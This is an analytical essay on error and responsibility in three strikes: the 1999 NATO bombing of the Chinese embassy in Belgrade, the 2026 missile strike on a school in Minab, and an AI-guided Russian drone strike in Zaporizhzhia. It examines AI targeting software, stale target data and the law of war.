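The B-2 bomber had flown from Missouri. Each of its five 2,000-pound bombs steered itself by GPS to programmed coordinates. The crew could not recognise an embassy at night from their height and speed. One of the bombs went through the roof of the ambassador's residence but did not explode, which probably saved his life, according to the BBC's *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy*.

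The bombs killed three journalists: Shao Yunhuan, 48, of the Xinhua news agency, and a newly married couple, Xu Xinghu, 31, and Zhu Ying, 27, of the newspaper Guangming Daily. A committee of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, estimated that 15 people were injured. Pickering said 20, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government* gives 21, and Dumbaugh gives 27.

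The answer to both test questions is yes. A flawless flight on the same instructions would have killed these people, because the bombs did fly as instructed and killed them. With correct coordinates and the same performance, the bombs would have landed about 300 metres away, and the people in the embassy would very probably have survived. A man interviewed by the BBC was about 100 metres from the embassy with his son when the blast knocked them both down, and neither was hurt.

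Hamre also concluded that nothing in the execution phase had contributed to the error. He contrasted the embassy bombing with other accidents in the campaign. In one, a confused pilot was off by about a mile and hit a hospital, which was an execution error made by a human. In another, a train ran onto a bridge as a bomb was falling towards it, much as civilians arrive late in the hypothetical.

"Wrong entry" is a better label for Belgrade than "stale data", because the coordinates had never been those of the building that the planners meant to hit. The outdated databases did not supply those coordinates, and they would have done no harm if the officer had located the directorate correctly. According to Tenet, staff would have recognised and corrected the officer's mistake if the databases had been right. The deaths therefore required both mistakes, and both were in the target data.

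Once the coordinates were wrong, the bombs' accuracy made deaths more likely. A common measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the bombs land. If the misses follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, a bomb's chance of landing within a distance *r* of the aim point is 1 − 2^(−(*r*/CEP)²). Suppose a building is a circle with a radius of 25 metres. A bomb with a CEP of 10 metres will hit it about 99 percent of the time, and one with a CEP of 100 metres about 4 percent of the time. Five of the less accurate bombs would have about a one in five chance of hitting it even once.

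Inaccurate bombs give the people at a mistaken aim point some chance of escaping, which accurate guidance takes away. They aren't safer for a city, though, since the ones that miss may land on people's homes. Earlier success may also have made the reviewers less careful. Pickering said that everyone had high confidence in the procedures because they had produced many correct locations in the past.

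### A chain of people instead of a programmer

No single person set the bombs' target. One officer estimated a position, a mapping analyst put it in a database, reviewers in Europe and Washington accepted it, and a crew received it. AFIO, an association of former intelligence officers, says in its summary of the New York Times investigation that President Clinton was among those who reviewed the target document. Others contributed by failing to act, including those who should have updated the embassy's address after 1996.

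Bo distinguishes programmers from users, and everyone at fault here was on the users' side. None of them made their mistake by writing software, and there is no sign that the engineers who wrote the bombs' guidance software made one. The wrong coordinates still count as a programming error, because that term includes mistakes in target data.

Tenet accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure, but said he would have approved the same file if it had reached him, because he would have assumed his staff had already asked the necessary questions. An extra approval from someone more senior would therefore probably not have saved anyone.

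In April 2000 the CIA fired one mid-level employee and punished six others, including a senior officer and four managers, according to Swan's *CIA-Embassy* (2000) for Voice of America. The six received warnings or reprimands that barred them from raises and promotions for a year. Tenet praised the officer who had raised the doubt, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. A lawyer for one of the reprimanded men called them scapegoats and said it was unjust to blame individuals for a system's failure. The Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable* reports that another CIA employee later sued, claiming that his boss could have prevented the bombing by checking with people who knew Belgrade first-hand.

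The lawyer has a point, because the review system existed to catch mistakes like the officer's and failed to catch this one. But a faulty system does not excuse everyone who worked in it. Several people accepted the location when they could have asked where it came from.

No one faced criminal charges. The ICTY committee held that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also thought senior leaders should not be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The committee did not discuss whether those officials might be criminally liable. It advised against an investigation, and the tribunal's prosecutor, Carla Del Ponte, decided not to open one into any part of NATO's campaign, according to the ICTY's *Prosecutor's Report on the Nato Bombing Campaign* (2000).

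The United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. It called the payment "voluntary" to avoid acknowledging legal liability, as Dumbaugh explains. It also agreed to pay China $28 million for the embassy, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage protesters had done to American diplomatic buildings.

### China's rejection of the accident account

The Chinese government never accepted that the bombing was a mistake. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000) argues that the United States must have known where the embassy was and how foreign missions in Belgrade were laid out. The ministry found it illogical to choose a bombing target with a method meant for soldiers in the field. It said the United States often updates its databases and keeps targets separate from places it must not hit, and considered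 it inconceivable that every review had failed.

These objections show that the mistake was extraordinary, but an organisation can easily fail to use what some of its members know. In October 1999, Britain's Observer and Denmark's Politiken published more direct evidence of intent. They cited unnamed NATO sources who said that the embassy was relaying Yugoslav army communications and that NATO had therefore removed it from a list of prohibited targets. The US secretary of state called the story "balderdash".

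Other facts added to the suspicion. The bombs destroyed the embassy's intelligence centre, and two of the dead were reportedly intelligence officers (Schmitt, 1999, *Two Victims in U.S. Raid Reportedly Were Spies*). Tenet had said that satellite images showed no flags or seals, but the BBC describes a large red flag, a bronze plaque and a green-tiled roof. FAIR also points out that NATO never bombed the directorate afterwards, despite its supposed value. This is odd, though commanders may not have wanted to bomb the same neighbourhood again.

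The evidence for an accident is stronger. Steven Lee Myers of the New York Times interviewed more than thirty officials and found many blunders but no sign of intent. He said no journalist had since matched the two newspapers' claims, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *NATO bombed a Chinese embassy* (2024). Pickering argued that a conspiracy would have had to include database errors dating back to 1997, before anyone could have foreseen the war. The tribunal's findings add little independent support, because its committee relied mainly on public statements and received only general answers when it asked NATO about specific incidents.

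The bombs' performance cannot settle the dispute, because the coordinates and the flight could have been exactly the same if someone at the CIA had wanted to hit the embassy. Only the answer to the second test question would change, because the instructions would have been the ones that person intended.

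## Minab, 2026: a school struck during the war in Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Unlike the Belgrade coordinates, the Minab coordinates had probably been correct years earlier, because the school building was once part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The strike therefore looks like a real case of the stale-data variant. It also raises a question about the role of AI that Belgrade did not, because by 2026 US planners were using AI software to find and rank targets.

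### What happened

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that flies itself to stored coordinates. Operators can redirect recent versions in flight. The evidence includes video from Iranian state media that appears to show Tomahawks hitting the compound around the school, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Iranian media also published photographs of Tomahawk parts on a table outside the school. The video is better evidence because someone could have brought the parts from elsewhere.

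President Trump at first blamed Iran, telling reporters on 7 March, "It was done by Iran" (The Intercept, 2026). He later said he was not certain who was to blame and would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and US officials have since confirmed American involvement to several news organisations.

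The death toll is less certain. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gave 156 civilians killed, including 120 children. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (Sputnik, 2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an Iranian state report, gave 168 people killed, including 123 children aged 7 to 12. In July CNN cited another figure from Iranian state media, 168 children and 14 adults, but the 168 may be the total number of dead, misreported as the number of children.

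The intended target was almost certainly the naval base. Sources told CNN, in the July report that Egypt Independent republished, that the US military had believed the site was a naval base. On 10 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, alleged that people in Iran were using schools to launch attacks. The officials who described the preliminary inquiry instead attributed the strike to outdated data.

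The Pentagon has not published its findings. Investigators sent them in April to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. An official told CNN that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but O'Connor reported at the end of November that the Pentagon still had not released them.

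Iran's president said in September that he would raise the children's deaths at the UN General Assembly, according to Egypt Independent's *Iranian president will talk about a deadly school strike* (2026). Sputnik reported in November that Iran had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries. Families and survivors testified at a first civil hearing in Tehran, according to *‘They never came home’* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

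### A target file about ten years out of date

Satellite images show that a wall or fence was added between 2013 and 2016, separating the building from the base. A Washington Post analysis, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. In 2022, new walls separated a medical clinic from the buildings around it. The strike also hit the clinic, but in March it was unclear whether anyone there had died.

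The Associated Press, in a report also carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said the school was one of more than thirty of the same name for children whose families had close ties to the Guard or other state institutions, so its location was not strange. The Associated Press places it inside the base's outer wall, while Livingstone puts it less than 100 yards from the base.

According to WRTV, Central Command used target coordinates based on outdated data from elsewhere in the defence establishment. If the missile flew to those coordinates, as the available accounts imply, the answer to the first test question is that a flawless flight on the same instructions would have killed the people in the school. Instructions that were correct on the day of the strike would have spared most of them, because planners would have removed the school from the target list. Missiles aimed at the rest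 of the base could still have hurt children so close by.

The Minab strike fits the pattern of the stale-data variant. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the building had not always been a school, but it is unclear exactly when the school opened. The target data probably went out of date around 2016, about ten years before the strike, whereas the file in the warehouse story was out of date by days.

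The length of the delay affects who is to blame. The planners in the warehouse story needed fresh surveillance to learn that the rockets had gone. The school in Minab had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times, so anyone could have found it online. The US military also had a warning in its own records. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019 but that nobody ever saw the note. In that account, the investigators' two central findings were the missed note and computer systems that did not exchange information. As in Belgrade, the people choosing targets lacked correct information that the government already had.

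O'Connor's summary of the press reports refers to "ignored warnings", which suggests that someone read the warnings and set them aside. An officer who does that is much more blameworthy than one who never receives a warning. If the Los Angeles Times is right, most of the blame for the missed note belongs to whoever ran a system in which an analyst could correct a record without the correction reaching anyone.

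Wes Bryant, the senior adviser on targeting at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection until 2025, told The Intercept that the attack was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He also said US forces commonly relied on outdated imagery. If they did, the people who tolerated the practice share the blame with those who handled this file.

### How software shapes a target list

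Minab was what the US military calls a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance. Albergotti (2026) describes the usual process for striking such targets in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Intelligence staff build a list of targets over decades, and Central Command maintains it under the scrutiny of military lawyers. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

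Software can now contribute to every part of this process. The main American system, the Maven Smart System, was built by Palantir and grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to apply AI to surveillance. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the system's object-detection algorithms, trained on large amounts of imagery, and its single display, which combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text. A decision-support system like this can affect the choice of targets in at least four ways.

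- *Finding.* Computer vision marks vehicles or buildings that a person might have overlooked.
- *Summarising.* A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, scans documents about a place and condenses them. A document in an unconnected database will not appear in the summary.
- *Ranking.* The system suggests which targets to hit first, and with which weapons.
- *Checking.* Software compares images over time and marks changes, such as a new wall.

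The finding stage had fatal consequences in Syria in 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that, while most surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who lost his right arm, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The commander made the decision to attack, but he might not have known about the vehicle without the software.

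Software also leaves people less time to check targets. Albergotti writes that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. In O'Connor's article, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, warns that operators have very little time to review what these systems produce, and predicts mistakes. As a made-up example, suppose 20 entries on a list of 1,000 targets are wrong because they are out of date. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of these errors let two through. If a faster pace means they catch only half, they let ten through. US and Israeli forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month of the war. At the same rates, that would mean 26 wrong strikes at the slower pace and 130 at the faster one.

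Albergotti argues, by contrast, that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake in Minab because it can take in far more information than a human-led review. This is plausible for software that someone has asked to look for new walls or search the web, but much less so for software that ranks the entries in an old database, since it would repeat the database's error. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on autonomy and AI at CNA and has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions nobody challenges. He said AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

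### What software did in Minab

In a letter of 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, but no published finding answers that question.

| Question | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Did US forces use Maven in the opening attack? | Yes |
| Did software first classify the building as military? | Almost certainly not |
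| Did software propose it for the strikes of 28 February? | Not established |
| Did software rank it or suggest a weapon for it? | Not established |
| Did anyone ask software to compare old and new images? | Not established |
| Did people rely too much on software? | Press reports citing officials say so, but the Pentagon has published nothing |

The second answer follows from the dates. The building had stopped being part of the base by about 2016, and the US military introduced Maven's algorithms into its operations in December 2017. So the military label was probably correct when someone first applied it, and it was older than the software. The dates don't show how the old entry moved up the list for the first day of the war in 2026. A program could have moved it, or staff could have done so without any help.

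Many accounts mention the general use of AI in the war alongside the strike on the school. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. O'Connor says that Maven made the opening bombardment possible and that the school was among the sites hit in that bombardment. Neither statement shows that Maven suggested the school as a target.

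Albergotti's sources, mostly unnamed, blamed people instead of AI, and he wrote that the early speculation about AI was wrong. His evidence does not establish that, because he published on 18 March, before investigators had submitted their findings, and much of his account describes how the military normally handles such targets, not what it did with this one. He also wrote that it was unclear whether anyone had requested the computer comparison of images. His account of a long-standing, human-made list still fits what has emerged since, including the note from 2019.

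The later reports of "over-reliance on AI" do not necessarily contradict him. The phrase could mean that software proposed the school as a target, but it could equally mean that reviewers stopped looking for outdated entries because they expected software to catch them. In the second case, the software would have played no part in choosing the target, but people's trust in it would still have been one of the causes of the strike.

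### Early AI-assisted targeting in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether decision-support systems make civilian deaths more or less common. In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, published an attempt to find out using data from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Somalia is a natural choice because engineers first trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage recorded there.

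The study compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after, using records of alleged US strikes that Airwars has kept since 2007. The arrival date comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The numbers below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from those numbers.

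| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 therefore correspond to more strikes and about 19 to more deaths per strike. The rise in deaths per strike may be partly due to chance. About nine of the 64 earlier strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of the 153 later ones (one in five). If the risk of a strike harming civilians had not changed, a gap that large would still occur by chance perhaps a quarter of the time.

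The larger problem is that much else changed at the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths without any AI. There is also no comparison group, such as a similar area where the rules changed but Maven did not arrive.

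Outsiders also do not know which strikes used the software, because the military classifies that information. The Intercept itself calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role. The study's more limited claim is that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reply to advocates who say it did, but the data could not have revealed a modest improvement, since looser rules might have hidden it.

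Manson also reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. The Intercept does not apply these figures to Somalia, whose terrain was included in the algorithms' training.

Palantir, which took over Project Maven after Google left in 2018, told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war. Bot Mutiny notes that the article contains no response from the Pentagon.

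### When a machine helps to program the target

The thought experiment's choice between human programming and machine error assumes that people do the work before launch and the machine takes over afterwards. Suppose instead that a program labels the warehouse a rocket store because lorries visit at night, when it actually holds flour. A commander looks at the entry for twenty seconds and approves it, and the drone flies there without error. The answer to both test questions is yes, so this is a programming error. But a machine made the original mistake, and the commander failed to notice it.

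So a programming error need not start with a person. The drone's autonomy also does not matter here, because a crewed aircraft given the same list would have bombed the same flour.

An officer can find out whether a building is a school without knowing why a program listed it, just as an officer can check an informant's tip without knowing how the informant thinks. The officer does need time and a source of information other than the program. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* therefore goes too far when it argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target verifies nothing, because nobody can inspect the reasoning behind the recommendation.

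The article also argues that people cannot verify enough targets for a thousand strikes a day. That is one strike every 86 seconds, but a hundred teams working in parallel would have nearly two and a half hours for each target, and staff can check a standing list months ahead. So we can't tell from the pace of the opening attack how long anyone spent checking the school.

The article also raises a worry, which it credits to Laurie Blank of Emory University, that errors in training an AI model can precede a death by years, obscuring the connection between the person who made the mistake and the person who died. The difficulty is real, but Minab suggests that it is not unique to AI, since an ordinary record that nobody corrected for about ten years obscures the connection in much the same way.

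Rules on autonomous weapons may not help here. The Intercept concludes that the UN definition would not cover target identification systems such as Maven, because it requires a single system to both select and strike targets. Even on Sari's broader reading, a person's approval would probably keep Maven and a missile from together counting as an autonomous weapon.

But others can share responsibility with the person who approves a strike. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. If a program can rank a thousand targets but doesn't flag an entry that is ten years old, the officials who ordered it without that feature share the blame with the commander who had twenty seconds to approve its output.

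## Zaporizhzhia, 2026: a drone that chose its own aim point

The weapons that hit the embassy in Belgrade and the school in Minab carried out the instructions people gave them, and the reported mistakes were all in the target data. On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone that resembles a model aeroplane, killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about 14 kilometres from the front. More was left to this drone's software. Its operators had reportedly sent it to a particular petrol station, where the software was to pick the aim point, the exact spot to hit, but the drone crashed into a wall before it got there.

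Few real strikes come as close to the hypothetical. The main difference is that this drone chose its aim point when it arrived, while the hypothetical drone has nothing left to choose by then.

### The strike on 6 July

*A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times investigation of the strike, cites Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to one station, and that once it was close it chose its exact target by itself, "most likely propane tanks". DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) adds that the drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near a group of people sheltering there.

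The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. That evening bigmir)net's *Удар по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) still reported two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy.

The first official account differed slightly. The regional governor said that the drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there, according to Шподарева (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. Both versions could be true if the wall stood at the edge of the forecourt. Another drone may also have reached the station, since about six were flying together, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of the investigation. The later account is more detailed and draws on the wreckage, so it is probably more reliable. However, the distance between the wall and the petrol station remains unclear, and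 it affects whether an accurate flight would have saved anyone.

### How the drone works

The pilot of an ordinary Molniya typically steers it by watching the picture from a forward-facing camera, as UNITED24 Media explains. The version Russia has been testing in Zaporizhzhia has a camera but no antenna. It replaces the pilot with a Jetson Orin, a small computer that Nvidia sells to students and developers for a few hundred dollars.

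The first of the computer's two jobs is to keep the drone on course to the target. Operators load pictures of the terrain before launch, and the software compares them with the camera's view during the flight. When a river bend or road junction in the live view matches one in a stored picture, the software can work out the drone's position and correct its heading. This works even when jamming blocks satellite signals. DroneXL describes the same method in the V2U, an earlier Russian drone with the same computer.

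Near the station, the computer has to recognise objects. Engineers train such a program on thousands of images until it can find, say, a truck or a river in a new picture. Typically the program marks part of the picture, labels it and gives the label a score. If the label is on the list of things to attack and the score is high enough, the drone steers towards that part of the picture until it hits something. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the drone's makers had trained it in virtual reality to track specific objects.

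The drone has no radio link, so defenders have no signal to detect or jam. On 3 July, three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using these Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors no longer helped, according to Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*. Without a link, no Russian operator could see the people by the wall and turn the drone away.

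Software that steers a fixed-wing drone at a propane tank glimpsed past the corner of a building could easily turn too late to miss the building, even if it has identified the tank correctly. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop or hover, and it needs room to turn. At speed *v* and bank angle *φ*, its turning radius is *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For example, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour and banking at 45 degrees has a turning radius of about 80 metres. To shift 15 metres sideways, it must start turning some 46 metres before the wall, less than two seconds from impact. The real Molniya's figures may be different.

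### How good is the evidence?

Ukrainian commanders first suspected that software was guiding the drones because they found Nvidia Jetson computers and no antennas in the wreckage. Neither finding proves this. As DroneXL points out, a drone with no antenna may just be flying to stored coordinates on an old-fashioned autopilot. DroneXL argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson, but a drone that matches the ground against stored pictures also needs a capable computer, even if it then dives on a fixed point.

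The code is the better evidence. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the attack was unencrypted, so they could see terrain pictures and code listing the kinds of target the drone could recognise, such as propane tanks. But nobody outside Ukraine is known to have checked this. Times reporters saw the debris of two drones and photographed the computers inside, which Nvidia identified from the photographs as Jetson Orins. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence for what was on the computer and what happened on this particular flight therefore comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them.

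Even if all of that is accurate, the code shows only what the drone could recognise, not what it had recognised when it hit the wall. A flight log could settle that, but the phrase "most likely" suggests that the investigators had none and inferred the tanks from the drone's training.

Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, so there is no competing account. The Ukrainian account is still fairly credible, because officials were describing such drones before this strike. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says* (2026) reports that the mayor of Kharkiv said in May that Russia was using V2U drones with AI, programmed specifically to target petrol stations. Beskrestnov's warning followed in early July. Officials are therefore unlikely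 to have made up the AI to explain these three deaths. If they are right, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with this kind of targeting system killing civilians, according to Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Later accounts differ on what people chose and what the software chose. The headline on Kramer's article says AI guided the drone "entirely", although the text says that people chose the station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes that human operators programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, whereas Kramer's sources say the software picked them. These two statements can be reconciled, because people decided during the drone's development that it should attack objects of this kind, and the software was supposed to find one at the station.

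### Where the attack went wrong

In the attack, people chose a station, software was to choose the tanks, and the drone had to fly the last stretch, where the reported failure occurred.

A flawless flight on the same instructions might have spared these three people without making the attack any less deadly. The drone would have flown past the building, so its warhead would probably have exploded further from the wall. But a warhead that bursts a full propane tank can start a fireball tens of metres wide. If the wall was close to the forecourt, the fire could have reached the same people. If it was further away, they would probably have lived, but customers or staff at the pumps might have died instead.

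As far as anyone has reported, correct instructions with the same flight would not have spared them, because the drone already had the right station and the right pictures of the route. If the answer to the first question is also no, both answers match those for the navigation-failure variant, and the miss was an execution error. It may also have been a programming error. If the engineers gave the drone no way to detect a building in its path, or tested that ability only in simulation, the fault was in its software before it took off.

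Calling the crash an execution error does not clear the people who launched the drone. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes so that they could fix them. If so, they expected mistakes and still chose to test the system over a city. Heller excuses a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions, but that excuse does not apply here, because someone who launches an experimental drone among apartment buildings has reason to suspect it will fail, even if they cannot predict exactly where it will hit.

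There is no report that the software mistook something else for a tank. Since the drone crashed before reaching the station, we can learn little from the strike about whether its recogniser would have worked there. A correct choice of aim point could still have contributed to the crash. Suppose the apartment building stood between the approaching drone and the tanks, while the path to the pumps was clear. Aiming at the pumps would then have spared the victims, even though the software had chosen what its makers wanted it to choose.

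The operators apparently meant to attack a petrol station and sent the drone to one. Their choice of station involved no wrong entry and, as far as we know, no stale data. If "correct instructions" means the instructions they intended, the drone already had them, and the answer to the second question is no. If the law did not allow an attack on the station, the correct instruction was to stay on the ground, and the answer is yes. Reading "correct" as "true on the day" does not help, because nobody had a false belief about the building. The two questions are designed to sort errors, and deliberately attacking a civilian place is not an error.

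### Was the petrol station a military objective?

An object counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A petrol station can pass this test if an army fills its vehicles there. Viktor Kevliuk, a defence expert quoted in Kyiv Independent's *Russian drone attacks make stopping for gas in Ukraine a deadly gamble* (2026), says Ukrainian troops rely "heavily" on commercial stations behind the front because the army's own depots cannot meet demand. He says the attacks have caused local shortages for both soldiers and civilians, including in the Zaporizhzhia region.

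Ukraine reportedly does the same across the border. Russian media reported that Ukrainian forces hit 19 petrol stations in Russia's Belgorod region over five days in late July. Ivan Stupak, a former officer of Ukraine's security service, defended the strikes by naming the front-line routes the stations served and describing how Russian troops refuelled there. The law requires this kind of reason, but it has to hold for each station an army attacks.

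The Russian campaign looks much less discriminating. *Russia’s new target* (Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports that it hit more than 200 gas stations in June and July. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, counted 54 strikes aimed at stations in the city in 24 days, and said the stations had no military significance. The governor of the Mykolaiv region said Ukraine's military doesn't refuel at such stations, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia bombs Ukrainian gas stations to get smoke for its TV*. Both officials have an obvious interest in saying so, and Kevliuk contradicts them on the facts, but he still thinks the campaign is aimed primarily at civilians. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, posted a video showing off nine of the strikes.

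The choice of propane tanks doesn't help the Russian case much. Stations keep their main fuel tanks underground, and the usual repair is to replace the pumps, which costs about $20,000 to $30,000. An attack on the forecourt can close a station for a while and frighten its customers, but most of the fuel remains in the underground tanks.

The key questions are whether Ukrainian troops used this station and whether the people who chose it had good reason to think so. Finding a station to attack takes almost no intelligence work because Ukrainian licensing law puts the exact addresses in a public registry, as Euromaidan Press' *Russia is hitting Ukrainian fuel stations 20 times a week* (2026) explains. But an address does not show who fills up there, and Russia has not given a reason for attacking this station.

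The station was therefore probably a civilian object, though evidence that soldiers depended on it could change that assessment. If it was civilian, the worst wrong was choosing it as the target before take-off, and the attack would have been unlawful even if the drone had flown perfectly. If it was a military objective, the planners still had to weigh the expected harm to people who would be there on a Monday morning.

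Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports analysts' worry that such weapons leave machines to interpret the laws of war and decide what counts as a legitimate target. In Zaporizhzhia, people had already made the most important legal judgement by choosing the station. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that preliminary Ukrainian assessments identify Russia's 50th Varyag brigade as the main operator of the AI version of the Molniya, working alongside Rubicon. These assessments are not evidence about who launched this drone, but an investigator trying to identify the people who chose the station could start with those units.

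### Target or aim point?

A target is the object an attack is meant to destroy or disable, and an aim point is the spot on it the weapon should hit. A bridge is one target, but planners may give it an aim point on each pier. People usually choose both. A report reproduced by the AI Incident Database describes the crew of a Ukrainian drone, the Bumblebee, focusing its camera on the eastern side of a building, checking the picture against a map and locking on. They then flipped a switch and the drone finished the attack alone, losing its signal on the way down. Both drones flew the last stretch themselves, but the Bumblebee's crew had looked at the building during the attack and picked the part to hit.

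The Geneva text excludes a weapon from its class when people have determined the specific target, so how it applies to the Molniya depends on whether the target was the station or a propane tank. If it was the station, people chose it, and the Molniya is outside the class, like the drone in the hypothetical. If it was a propane tank, people supplied only a target category and left the machine to find an instance of it, which would put the Molniya in the class. Under the American directive, the Molniya is semi-autonomous on the first reading and autonomous on the second.

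One way to decide whether the target was the station or the tank is to ask what the drone would have done at a station with no propane tanks. The question is realistic because the Kyiv Independent reports that some owners are removing their tanks or encasing them in concrete. If the drone would have hit a pump or the shop roof instead, the operators were attacking the station, and the tanks were the preferred place to hit it. If it would have flown on until it recognised a tank in somebody else's yard, the tank was the target, the station was only where the search began, and the drone belongs with the weapons that armies send to search an area.

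The reported facts better support the station reading. In every detailed account, the operators sent the drone to one particular station, and a tank on the forecourt is part of the station. Local officials also told Kramer that Russia's test drones had been targeting pumps as well as tanks, so the software may have been able to aim at something else if it found no tank. This is still a guess about the code, and someone who has read the code could refute it by showing that nothing confined the drone to the station.

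Even if the tanks were the target, the Molniya wouldn't necessarily belong to the class. The operators may have meant "the tanks at this station", which is arguably a specific group that people had determined, much like Norway's convoy on a particular road. The machine would then have chosen only among members of that group.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and doubts that the law can assign responsibility when human intent is so far removed from the deaths. "Selected a target category" accurately describes the drone's training, but for the attack itself the operators also selected a place. In a great many strikes, nobody selects a victim. Nobody in the chain of decisions that led to the Belgrade strike selected the three journalists as victims, for example. Definitions of autonomous weapons depend on who chose the thing under attack,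 and people can choose that without having any particular victim in mind.

The station reading could be abused. If an army can name a petrol station and leave the choice of tank to software, it might also name an industrial estate, or a town, and describe every building in it as an aim point. The law of war already forbids something similar. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, bans bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. The Geneva exclusion could borrow that idea, so that people would count as having chosen the target only if everything the software might aim at was part of the one object they had picked. An industrial estate with thirty owners would fail this test, but a single petrol station would pass if the software could not aim at anything outside it.

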